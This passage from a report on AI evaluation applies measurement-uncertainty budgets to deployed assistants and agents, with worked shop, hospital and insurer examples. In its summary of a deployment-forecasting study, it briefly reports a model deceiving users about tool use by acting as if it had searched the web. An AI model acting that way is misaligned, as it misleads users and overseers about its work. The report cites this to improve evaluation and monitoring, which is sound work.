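Suppose the assistant fails on 2 per cent of easy cases and 10 per cent of hard ones. A test with 20 per cent hard cases gives a failure rate of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent, which is within the 5 per cent limit. If half the cases in use are hard, the rate is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.0 per cent, which is over the limit.

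This difference of 2.4 points is a bias, so the shop should add it to the result. Entering it as an uncertainty would leave the estimate at 3.6 per cent and treat rates of 1.2 and 6.0 per cent as equally likely.

Only the remaining doubt about the mix is uncertainty. If p is the share of hard cases, and the failure rates are θ₁ on easy cases and θ₂ on hard ones, the sensitivity coefficient of p is θ₂ − θ₁, just as for the share of cases that meet a tool fault. The contribution to the budget is

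|θ₁ − θ₂| · u(p)

If the shop expects 50 per cent hard cases, with a standard uncertainty of 5 points, the contribution is 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 points. If the assistant did equally well on both kinds of case, the contribution would be zero however little the shop knew about the mix.

With more than two kinds, errors in the shares are correlated because the shares must add up to 100 per cent. If the shop estimates the shares from a random sample of N past cases, their contribution to the uncertainty is √((Σ pₖθₖ² − θ²)/N). For the post-Christmas mix of late, unwanted and damaged goods, a sample of 400 would contribute about 0.2 points. That figure covers only the error from sampling last year's records. This year's mix may be different, and the shop could compare several past years to see how much it usually changes.

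Reweighting can also increase the sampling uncertainty. In a test of 400 cases with 80 hard ones, it is 0.9 points for the tested mix but 1.7 points for the mix in use, because the 80 hard cases now determine half of the result. If the shop had known the mix beforehand, it could have reduced the uncertainty to 1.1 points by testing about 270 hard cases and 130 easy ones.

The correction assumes that cases of one kind are equally difficult in the test and in use, and it can't account for kinds the test left out. Suppose 2 per cent of cases after Christmas are gifts returned by someone who didn't place the order, and nobody has tested these. If the failure rate on the other cases is 3.7 per cent, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.6 to 5.6 per cent.

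Reweighting also does not help if the tested model is not the one in use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) gives a small example based on 128 responses to medical questions. A frontier model's answers in Hausa followed clinical guidelines, but its safety results did not apply where resources are scarce because the models people can run there are of a weaker class.

### A forecast checked against actual use

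*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of a new model's misbehaviour with its behaviour after release. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model in the same way. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

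Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. On the misbehaviours where a comparison was possible, they got it right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate as the simulation, which did better in 11 of 20 categories but not on average.

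Williams and colleagues also separated errors caused by the test environment from errors caused by using older conversations. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from real use had to come from the environment. They then compared those results with replays of GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of the older data. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was for a behaviour in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. With a perfect test environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since fixed.

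If the shop already uses an older version of the assistant, it could run a similar check by replaying past cases with that version and comparing the failure rate with the one in actual use. A large difference would suggest a fault in the test setup.

Replaying cases is harder when the assistant uses tools, because the order records will have changed and a live payment tool would issue real refunds. For internal coding work, Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original run, the files as they stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and imitated runs, it chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when the imitating model had none of this material.

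Forecasts of this quality may be too rough for the shop's decision. They were wrong by an average factor of 1.75, or 2.44 when the researchers started from public conversations from 2023 and 2024. If the shop's estimate of 3.7 per cent were too low by a factor of only 1.35, the true rate would be about 5 per cent, which is the limit. Forecasts of refund errors may be more accurate than these averages suggest, because some of the misbehaviours studied are much rarer, and rare events are harder to predict in relative terms. However, OpenAI used the same grading model before and after release, so a consistent grading error could affect both figures without showing up when they are compared.

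### Scores that stand in for the purpose

After release, OpenAI could observe the same quantity it had forecast. But many tests measure a substitute for what people want from a system, and a good score on the substitute may not mean that the system does what they want.

In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts and with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not match the learning gains any better, and many matched them worse. Combining models didn't help, and the match with learning often got worse even when Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which the combined models were unanimous.

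They then put the ratings and the learning gains on a standard scale, squared the difference between each pair, and used generalizability theory to split up the variation in this error. The choice of model accounted for 7 per cent and the choice of prompt for 2 per cent. Adding the simpler interactions brought the share that depended reliably on model and prompt to 15 per cent. Larger shares came from particular combinations, such as one model rating one aspect of one lesson (19 per cent), and from unexplained variation (24 per cent). A school could not count on switching models or rewriting its prompt to make the ratings match learning better.

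Those shares are uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the prompt's share, for example, runs from 0 to 58 per cent. A teacher's yearly learning gain is also too noisy for any rating of part of a lesson to match closely, so part of the error probably does not come from the models. The study is still a useful warning for the shop. If the assistant's real purpose is to keep customers, the rate of wrong refunds is a substitute measure, and a budget for that rate leaves out the link between correct refunds and customers coming back.

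Many safety tests use a more distant substitute, a questionnaire that describes a situation to a language model and asks what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model would act. An agent may have to notice, among emails, chat messages and files, the facts that a questionnaire gives in a short paragraph. It can also do anything its tools allow, whereas a questionnaire usually offers only a few options. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also expect the model's interaction with its surroundings and its internal processing to differ between the two settings.

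They call their evidence preliminary and the question open. But tests that rely on questionnaires assume that the answers carry over to other scaffolds and situations, and someone has to show that they do. Asking the shop's assistant whether it would refuse a dishonest claim does not replace sending it dishonest claims. Without data linking the answers to actions, the shop has no basis for converting the answers into a failure rate or for estimating the uncertainty of that conversion.

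### Users and human review

Tests with fixed prompts leave out what users do. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a NIST pilot that looked at this. Five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios: discussing television series without spoilers, planning meals and planning trips. The pilot had three levels of testing. Model testing used fixed prompts, in red teaming people tried to make the applications break their rules, and in field testing people used them for realistic tasks.

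NIST (2025) gives example scores for three of the applications on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher scores mean more risk. These are the scores based on annotators' judgments of the conversations:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| Television information | 2.29 | 3.75 | 3.58 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.74 | 3.56 |

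The fixed prompts gave lower scores than field testing for two applications and a higher score for the third. A correction measured on one application could therefore worsen the estimate for another. The evidence is thin, though, because model testing used only three to eight prompts per scenario, the annotators' questions differed slightly between levels, and the scores have no stated uncertainties, which NIST plans to add. The field testers were also following instructions, with no real trip or meal depending on the answers.

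A randomised trial can get closer to real use. The shop could send a random half of its incoming cases to the assistant and the other half to staff, which would give both groups the same mix of cases on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that the model may be updated during a trial and that people in the comparison group may use AI without permission. It recommends fixing the model version and treating the result as evidence about one configuration.

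Human review needs its own entry in the budget. If staff check a share c of cases and correct a fraction d of the errors they see, the failure rate after review is θ(1 − cd), and the sensitivity coefficient of d is −cθ. Suppose θ is 4 per cent and the shop knows only that d is between 40 and 90 per cent, which gives d a standard uncertainty of 25/√3 ≈ 14 percentage points. This adds a component of 0.14 points to the uncertainty budget for the failure rate if staff check a quarter of cases and 0.58 points if they check all of them, so the shop needs a more precise estimate of d when it relies more on review.

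Staff who know that someone is measuring d will probably be more careful than usual, so the shop could add known errors to their ordinary work and count how many they correct. The shop also has to decide what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to 124 consultations. They reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist served as the reference.

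The assistant may not reliably pass difficult cases to staff. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which includes the 500 benchmark runs mentioned earlier, reports that most agents could not tell which tasks they would fail. The researchers used twelve measures of reliability, ran each task five times, reworded requests and introduced faults. Some agents failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. On a customer-service benchmark, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

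The researchers also found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They suggest that an agent with 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. These benchmark results come from models that are now about a year old or more, so they are indirect evidence about a current assistant in use. They are still a reason to measure the review entry again after an update, even if the new model scores higher.

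### Dark uncertainty

A budget covers only the differences that someone thought of. If several teams measure the same quantity and their results differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, metrologists call the excess dark uncertainty.

*Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chip manufacturing. Three methods measured the width of the same lines as 12.9 ± 0.3, 13.4 ± 0.2 and 12.6 ± 0.3 nanometres, at 95 per cent coverage. The last two results differ by 0.8 nanometres, which is more than four times the standard uncertainty of their difference (about 0.18 nanometres). A gap that large is very unlikely if both uncertainty budgets are complete.

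Dixson and colleagues use a random effects model, which in its simplest form is

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ

Here xᵢ is the result from method i, μ is the value that all the methods are meant to measure, and εᵢ is an error of the size stated in the method's own budget. λᵢ is a further error, specific to the method, that its budget leaves out. The standard deviation of these further errors, τ, is the dark uncertainty. The estimates are 0.5 nanometres for τ and 13.0 ± 0.8 nanometres for the width. Assuming that the methods were consistent would make the stated uncertainty up to five times too small.

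The same calculation would work for AI evaluations. Suppose three independent teams test the shop's assistant and find failure rates of 3.0, 4.2 and 6.0 per cent, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. The results have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so τ is about √(1.5² − 0.5²) = 1.4 points. The mean is 4.4 per cent. If the shop ignores τ, the uncertainty of the mean is 0.29 points and the conformance probability is 98 per cent. If it includes τ, the uncertainty rises to 0.87 points and the probability falls to about 75 per cent. If the shop had hired only the first team, it would have been almost certain that the assistant was within the limit.

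*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that four evaluators, including a judge model and the benchmark's own scoring, reached different verdicts on the same 2,160 agent attempts. Sampling can't explain the disagreement, because every evaluator assessed the same attempts. Some of it may come from different definitions of success, in which case the evaluators were measuring different quantities. Teams should agree on the measurand before comparing results.

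An estimate of τ from three results is very rough. In the chip example, its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 nanometres. The estimate also gives only the size of the problem, so someone still has to look for the cause. Dixson and colleagues advise against enlarging each stated uncertainty until the results appear consistent. In their example, a standard test for inconsistency stopped detecting the problem once they had added only a quarter of the necessary variance.

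As with a panel of judges, errors shared by all the teams stay hidden, for example if every team takes its cases from the same faulty records. For this purpose, three small evaluations with different judges, graders and cases may be more useful than one large one.

### Keeping the budget current

A test result from January may no longer apply in March. In the median category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of one model than between that model and the next. Updates to the system's instructions may explain some of this variation, but users experienced the changes whatever the cause.

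Different changes require different amounts of new work:

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Mix of cases | Reweight the existing results, and test any new kind of case |
| Refund policy | Update the reference answers and retest the affected kinds |
| Model, instructions or tools | Repeat the end-to-end test and recalibrate the judge |
| Staff or their workload | Measure again how many errors they correct |

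The shop can also use the budget to set a threshold for acting. Suppose the combined uncertainty is 0.6 percentage points and the shop requires a conformance probability of 95 per cent. The estimated failure rate can then be at most 5 − 1.645 × 0.6 = 4.0 per cent. The estimate reaches this level when damaged goods rise from 20 to 23 per cent of cases. This assumes the earlier failure rates for late, unwanted and damaged goods, and that late and unwanted goods stay in the same proportion to each other. The shop can check the share of damaged goods every week without grading replies.

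How often to re-evaluate a deployed AI system, what should trigger a re-evaluation and when to stop are still open questions, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports on three NIST workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. Participants asked for thresholds that would prompt a review, and complained about a lack of reliable reference answers. One called recording the uncertainty of monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

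Not every change is announced, so the shop should also grade a random sample of real cases. Suppose staff grade 50 cases a week and raise an alarm if they find at least 13 failures in four weeks. If the failure rate stays at 3.7 per cent, a four-week check gives a false alarm about 4 per cent of the time. If the rate doubles, the check detects it only about 72 per cent of the time. Sampling at this scale is too slow to replace a test after a known update, but it can find gradual changes and unannounced changes by a supplier.

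The sample also checks the transfer, since it has the actual mix, customers and tools. If the test predicted 3.7 ± 0.6 per cent and the first sample gives 6.5 ± 0.9, both with standard uncertainties, the difference is 2.6 times its own standard uncertainty. The shop should then look for a missing line in the budget. As more field cases accumulate, it can base its estimate more on them and less on the original test.

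### Why compliance logs may not answer the question

Companies often already keep records for regulators or for handling complaints, and using these is cheaper than grading a new sample. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses self-driving cars to show how such records can mislead. California had companies report how often a test car's automated system disengaged. A company that tests on difficult streets may report more disengagements than one that tests on easy ones, even if its cars are safer. The federal crash reports do not adjust for the distance driven, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others.

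Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches between such records and a claim about performance. The recorded event may not be the failure that matters, the number of opportunities for failure may be missing, the conditions may differ from those in the claim, and some events may go unrecorded. Dividing the number of crashes by the distance driven helps account for opportunities for failure. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human benchmarks, but its conclusion still depends on how well the benchmarks match the roads and conditions of those trips. Waymo could supply the mileage because it operates the cars, which also gives it an interest in the result.

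The shop's complaints log has similar faults. Suppose it contains 60 justified complaints from 10,000 cases, or 0.6 per cent. If one failure in six leads to a complaint, the actual failure rate is 3.6 per cent and the assistant is within the limit, but if only one in ten does, the rate is 6.0 per cent. Customers who received too much money will seldom complain. To find out what fraction of failures leads to complaints, the shop would have to grade a random sample of cases, and that sample would give it the failure rate directly.

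## A complete budget and the decision it supports

The following case and all its numbers are invented. A hospital receives discharge letters from other hospitals, some as typed files and some as scans. Its pharmacists copy each patient's medication list into the hospital's records. A supplier claims that its agent can do this "accurately". The agent, a model in a scaffold, reads the letter, looks up each drug in a database and fills in the record.

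The hospital and the supplier turn the claim into a measurand, the probability that the agent gets a letter wrong, for letters arriving between April and June. A letter fails if any drug, dose or frequency is wrong before the pharmacist's final check. The tolerance limit is a failure rate of 4.0 per cent. The hospital will accept the agent if the conformance probability, the probability that the true rate is within this limit, is at least 95 per cent. The team may extend the test once, pooling the old and new letters. Both sides sign these terms before the test.

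ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012), which has the same text as JCGM 106, applies to a single measurable quantity with an essentially unique true value and one or two stated limits. The failure rate meets these conditions well enough if pharmacists agree on what the letters say. But the rate does not measure how serious the errors are, so the hospital needs a separate limit and separate evidence for the most dangerous ones.

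### The test result

The team runs the agent on 1,000 past letters, including 200 scans. A judge model compares each copied list with its letter and flags 30 lists as wrong, a raw failure rate of 3.0 per cent.

Pharmacists have already audited the judge on 2,000 letters that the agent copied correctly and 200 that it copied wrongly. The judge passed 1,990 of the correct letters, so its specificity is 0.995, and flagged 180 of the faulty ones, so its sensitivity is 0.90. The corrected failure rate is the raw rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by sensitivity plus specificity minus one:

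(0.030 − 0.005)/0.895 = 2.79 per cent

### The budget

| Source | Evidence | Type | Standard uncertainty of the input (points) | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sampled | 30 flags in 1,000 letters | A | 0.54 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| Judge's specificity | 1,990 of 2,000 correct letters passed | A | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.17 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 180 of 200 faulty letters flagged | A | 2.12 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
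| Scaffold configuration | Crossed pilot with four configurations | A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Drug-lookup tool | Effect within ±0.5 points | B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Share of scanned letters | 20% ± 10 points | B | 5.77 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Combined | | | | | 0.83 |

The first three rows come from the sample and the judge's audit, through the same correction formula as before.

The supplier sells the agent in four configurations, and the hospital doesn't know which one it will get. In the pilot, the team ran the same letters through all four. After the team removed run-to-run noise, the four failure rates had a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The main test divided its letters equally among the configurations, so the uncertainty from not knowing which one the hospital will get is 0.27 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.30 points.

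The test used a frozen copy of the drug database, but the supplier updates the live one every month. The team replayed some letters with older copies and judged that an update could change the failure rate by at most 0.5 points in either direction. If the change is uniformly distributed over that range, the standard uncertainty is 0.5/√3 = 0.29 points.

The agent fails on about 1.6 per cent of typed letters and 7.6 per cent of scans, a difference of 6 points. Scans made up 20 per cent of the test, and staff expect between 10 and 30 per cent in use. The standard uncertainty of the share of scans is 10/√3 = 5.77 points, which contributes 0.06 × 5.77 = 0.35 points.

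If the six contributions are independent, they combine to 0.83 points. Sampling accounts for just over half of the total variance.

### The decision

For a required conformance probability of 95 per cent, the acceptance limit is 4.0 − 1.645 × 0.83 = 2.63 per cent. The estimate of 2.79 per cent is above this limit, and its conformance probability is Φ((4.0 − 2.79)/0.83), or about 93 per cent, so the hospital does not accept the agent.

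If the team had used only the raw score and its sampling error, it would have reached the opposite decision. A failure rate of 3.0 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.54 points gives a conformance probability of about 97 per cent. The agent misses the requirement because of the configuration, the lookup tool and the scans, which the usual error bars on a test score leave out. The judge's errors don't explain the difference, because correcting for them lowers the estimated failure rate, and a budget with only the first three rows would still give about 97 per cent.

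A probability of 93 per cent is also far from evidence that the agent is bad. UKAS gives an example rule for electronic diodes: accept a diode if its conformance probability is 95 per cent or more, reject it at 90 per cent or less, and set it aside as "undetermined" in between. The agent would be undetermined under that rule. The hospital's own rule has the same practical effect, because the agent stays out of use while the team extends the test.

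The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which can overstate the conformance probability when the uncertainty comes from very few observations. In another of UKAS's examples, a sample of motor oil passes if its conformance probability is at least 60 per cent. The oil passes under a normal distribution, which gives 66 per cent, but fails under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails and gives 59 per cent.

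The pilot's four configurations also provide only three degrees of freedom. To find the effective number for the whole budget, UKAS uses the Welch–Satterthwaite formula:

ν = u⁴/Σ(uᵢ⁴/νᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the contribution of row i and νᵢ is its degrees of freedom, which laboratories often treat as infinite for Type B rows. The result is about 170, because the configuration row is a small part of the total. The factor of 1.645 would rise to about 1.65, which makes no practical difference.

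### What the team should do next

If the estimate stays at 2.79 per cent, the combined uncertainty has to fall to (4.0 − 2.79)/1.645 = 0.73 points. The team can calculate the effect of each possible step before paying for it:

| Step | Combined uncertainty (points) | Acceptance limit | Conformance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 2.63% | 93% |
| Audit the judge on 4,000 correct letters instead of 2,000 | 0.82 | 2.65% | 93% |
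| Count the scans among 1,000 recent letters | 0.76 | 2.75% | 94% |
| Test 2,000 letters in total | 0.71 | 2.83% | 95% |
| Test 2,000 letters and count the scans | 0.63 | 2.97% | 97% |

Counting scans takes little work because nobody has to grade anything. If 200 of 1,000 recent letters are scans, this row's contribution falls from 0.35 to 0.08 points, which isn't enough by itself. The count could also change the estimate, because each extra percentage point of scans adds 0.06 points to the failure rate. Even after both steps, the agent would miss the requirement if scans made up more than about 23 per cent of letters.

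Testing 2,000 letters is just enough in theory, but only if the judge flags at most 30 of the 1,000 new ones. If its true flag rate is 3 per cent, the chance of that is only slightly better than even. Counting the scans raises the limit to 32 flags and the chance to about two in three. A team that wants a better chance needs to test more letters.

The choice of formula also matters when the margin is this small. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary successes and failures to the observed counts. With that adjustment and the other rows unchanged, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound after 2,000 letters is 4.01 per cent, just outside the tolerance. After both steps it is 3.87 per cent.

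The hospital could instead name one configuration in the contract and run all 1,000 letters in it, which would remove the configuration row. With the scans counted as well, the total would be 0.70 points, low enough without any new letters. But the estimate would then be that configuration's own failure rate, which might be higher than the average of the four.

All these totals assume that the configuration and tool rows are independent. They may not be, because the configurations might differ mainly in what the agent does when the lookup finds no match. If the two rows are fully correlated, their contributions sum to 0.59 points instead of combining to 0.42. The total rises from 0.83 to 0.93, and the conformance probability falls to about 90 per cent. Testing 2,000 letters and counting the scans would then reduce the total only to 0.75 points, which is above the target of 0.73.

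The two-step plan therefore works only if the correlation is below about 0.8. The team could check whether it is by running all four configurations with several versions of the database.

### What a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can check for five common errors:

| Error | What to ask | Example with the discharge letters |
|---|---|---|
| Missing row | Does every difference between the test and actual use have a row, or a stated reason for leaving it out? | Letters from the same ward may fail together. If this raises the sampling variance by half, the total is 0.93, not 0.83. |
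| Same effect counted twice | Could two rows reflect the same cause? | The sampling row already includes variation between runs. A separate row of 0.40 for it would raise the total to 0.92. |
| Bias entered as noise | Does anyone know the direction of the effect? | Suppose the hospital knows that 30% of its letters are scans. Correcting the estimate to 3.39% gives a conformance probability of 79%. Leaving it at 2.79% and adding 0.6 points of uncertainty gives 89%. |
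| Range chosen to pass | Who set the range, when, and from what evidence? | Halving the ranges for the tool and the scans gives a total of 0.733 and a conformance probability of 95.0%, with no new evidence. |
| Rule fixed after the result | Is there a dated record of the rule? | Lowering the requirement to 90% would turn the 93% into a pass. |

To find rows missing from the budget, the reviewer can follow a few real letters from arrival to finished record and note anything that differs from the test. For example, some letters might have handwritten corrections, which the test set left out. UKAS advises laboratories to compare results with each other partly because some systematic effects go unrecognised.

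As an exception to the rule about bias, UKAS lets a laboratory enter a known error as an uncertainty for convenience if the error is small beside the other contributions and doing so hardly affects the overall evaluation. The 0.6-point error in the table is as large as the largest contribution, so the exception doesn't apply.

Ranges based on judgement are harder to review, because a reviewer can't reject one just for relying on judgement. In its guidelines for its own measurement results, NIST asks staff to vary the inputs as fully as practicable, so that uncertainties rest on observed data. The team's replay of letters with older databases is reasonable evidence for ±0.5 points. If the supplier had proposed that figure without such evidence, the reviewer should check whether doubling the range would change the decision.

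Sometimes a customer offers to "accept the risk" and ignore uncertainty. UKAS points out that the customer cannot know what the risk is. Suppose the tolerance is ±1 and the measured value is 0.5. The item passes whether the standard uncertainty is 0.1 or 10, but its conformance probability is almost 100 per cent in the first case and 8 per cent in the second. Reporting the uncertainty after the decision doesn't solve the problem, because the uncertainty played no part in the decision.

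### Checking the judge's audit

The judge's sensitivity contributes the smallest uncertainty in the budget, at 0.07 points, but that figure covers only the sampling error from using 200 faulty letters. With a failure rate of 2.8 per cent, a team would have to read about 7,000 letters to find 200 natural failures. It may plant errors instead, and these may be easier to spot than the agent's own. If the judge's sensitivity to real errors is only 0.70, the corrected failure rate is 3.6 per cent, so the reviewer should ask where the faulty letters came from.

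The specificity depends on just ten false alarms. If a second pharmacist finds that one of those ten letters was wrong after all, the corrected failure rate rises by about 0.05 points. Checking all ten again would therefore be sensible.

Smaller audits can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same formula to systems that sometimes recommend items missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, the judge's specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* describes a judge that was right on 91 of 94 negative cases, a specificity of 0.968. A judge with that specificity would flag 3.2 per cent of perfectly copied letters, more than the 3.0 per cent flagged in the hospital's test, so the corrected rate would be negative.

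The reviewer also needs separate counts of false positives and false negatives, because the two can cancel in a net figure. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which together lowered the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The people labelling the items could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The hospital's pharmacists should therefore label each letter before they see the judge's verdict.

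Lee and colleagues show how to divide an audit between correct and faulty cases to get the shortest interval. For this judge and failure rate, the best ratio is about eight correct letters to each faulty one, so the team's ten to one is close.

Fiedler recommends reporting J, the denominator of the correction, with an interval. Here J is 0.895 ± 0.04, with k = 2. If the supplier wants to reuse an audit from an earlier version of the agent, it should report J for both versions and an interval for the difference. If that interval excludes zero, the old audit is unsuitable. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the versions match, since a small audit will nearly always give a wide interval.

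### What to report

Most published AI results leave out much of this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in about half of the cases.

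Reuel and colleagues propose a broad reporting framework that covers everything from the design of a test to its later maintenance. A claim of fitness for one purpose needs less than that. The minimum is enough for a reader to recalculate the decision and see what it leaves out:

| Item | Discharge-letter case |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Probability that the agent copies any drug, dose or frequency wrongly, per letter, April to June, before the pharmacist's check |
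| System tested | Model version, four scaffold configurations, date of the drug database |
| Tolerance and decision rule | 4.0%, with a conformance probability of at least 95% and one pooled extension allowed, signed before the test |
| Raw result | 30 of 1,000 letters flagged, 200 of the 1,000 being scans |
| Judge and audit | Judge's version and instructions; 1,990 of 2,000 correct letters passed; 180 of 200 faulty letters flagged; source of the faulty letters |
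| Corrected result | 2.79%, standard uncertainty 0.83 points |
| Budget | Every row, its evidence and any assumed correlations |
| Decision | Not accepted, because the conformance probability of 93% is below the required 95% |
| Exclusions | The most dangerous errors, which need separate evidence, and handwritten corrections |

UKAS has no fixed layout for the budget, but it generally recommends giving the uncertainty to two significant figures and the result to the same number of decimal places, and rounding only at the end. The expanded uncertainty with k = 2 is 1.7 points, so the team can report the failure rate as 2.8 ± 1.7 per cent. The team should state the coverage factor and explain that the decision uses the one-sided factor of 1.645. Otherwise a reader may conclude that the whole interval, up to 4.5 per cent, must be below the limit, which is a stricter rule than the hospital agreed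 to.

The report should also give the failure rates for typed letters and scans separately, so that another hospital can reweight them for its own mix. If 40 per cent of a hospital's letters are scans, the expected failure rate would be 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 7.6 = 4.0 per cent. This equals the limit, so the conformance probability would be only about one half.

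## What to do when the purpose is loosely defined

The hospital could draw up a budget for its agent because pharmacists mostly agree on whether a copied list matches a letter. Many organisations buy systems for purposes that are harder to check. Suppose an insurer buys an assistant that "helps staff answer customers' questions". The assistant drafts a reply, and an employee reads the draft before answering the customer. Reasonable people could disagree about what counts as a failure, and the failure rate depends on which definition they use.

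### A component that testing cannot reduce

JCGM's VIM defines definitional uncertainty as the component of measurement uncertainty that comes from "the finite amount of detail in the definition of a measurand". It is the lowest uncertainty achievable in practice when measuring that measurand, so more testing cannot reduce it. Any change in the detail of the definition changes the definitional uncertainty, and the evaluator has to assess it again.

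A slightly oval steel rod is 10.00 mm across at its narrowest and 10.04 mm at its widest. If someone asks for "the diameter" and the technician may measure in any direction, the width varies with a standard deviation of 0.014 mm. With a micrometer whose standard uncertainty is 0.002 mm, the combined standard uncertainty is 0.0143 mm. A micrometer with a standard uncertainty of 0.0002 mm would reduce it only to 0.0141 mm. The technician could average many directions and get a very precise 10.02 mm, but that is the mean diameter, a more specific quantity than the one requested.

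Different instruments can also give different results however accurate they are. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) describes three ways to measure a drilled hole that is not quite round. A micrometer gives the distance between two points, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that goes in, so the three results differ.

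Kacker (2018) argues in *True value and uncertainty in measurement* that loose definition is normal, because a description of a quantity specifies only the conditions that matter significantly. The description is therefore always incomplete, and every ordinary measurand has a range of true values. Similarly, the VIM entry, JCGM's *true quantity value*, allows people to treat a measurand as having an "essentially unique" true value only when the definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with the other components of the uncertainty.

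Kacker thinks the GUM's concept of uncertainty still works for a measurand with many true values, because the concept describes the values that people assign to the measurand. A coverage interval with a stated probability does not work, since there is no single true value for it to contain. A conformance probability seems to have the same problem, because it also assumes a single true value. Mari and colleagues want metrologists to adopt or develop mathematics for such measurands. The simplest tool available now is a range from the lowest value to the highest.

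### Three readings of one sentence

The insurer tests the assistant on 2,000 questions from customers, with a tolerance limit of 4 per cent for the failure rate. Its managers suggest three definitions of failure. The uncertainties below cover only the sampling of questions.

| What counts as a failure | Failure rate | Standard uncertainty (points) | Conformance probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft contains a false statement | 2% | 0.31 | over 99.9% |
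| The employee has to correct or complete the draft | 5% | 0.49 | 2% |
| The customer has to ask again | 9% | 0.64 | under 0.1% |

The assistant passes easily under the first definition and fails clearly under the other two. Testing ten times as many questions would cut each uncertainty by about two thirds, but the insurer would still have one pass and two fails.

### One uncertain quantity or several quantities

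The insurer could enter the spread as a number in its uncertainty budget. The VIM counts definitional uncertainty as a component of measurement uncertainty, and Phillips and colleagues call the disagreement between their three instruments an uncertainty source. Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, describes this as one of two legitimate strategies. If a rod's length varies with temperature and nobody specified the temperature, a laboratory can either enlarge the uncertainty or redefine the measurand as the length at 20 °C.

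If the three readings are equally plausible, their mean is 5.3 per cent and their standard deviation is 2.9 points. A row of 2.9 points would be far larger than any other in the budget, so the insurer could see that it should stop paying for more test questions and work on the definition.

But Phillips and colleagues also write that the three instruments measure fundamentally different quantities. If the measuring operation defines the measurand, Mari writes, then the hole has several diameters, and none of them is incompletely defined. Mari adds that few people hold this view strictly, because most give "diameter" a stable meaning taken from the geometry of circles.

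The insurer's three failure rates have no shared model of that kind. Making an oval rod rounder brings its widths closer together, but changing the assistant can lower one failure rate and raise another. Shorter drafts, for example, may contain fewer false statements but leave more for the employee to add.

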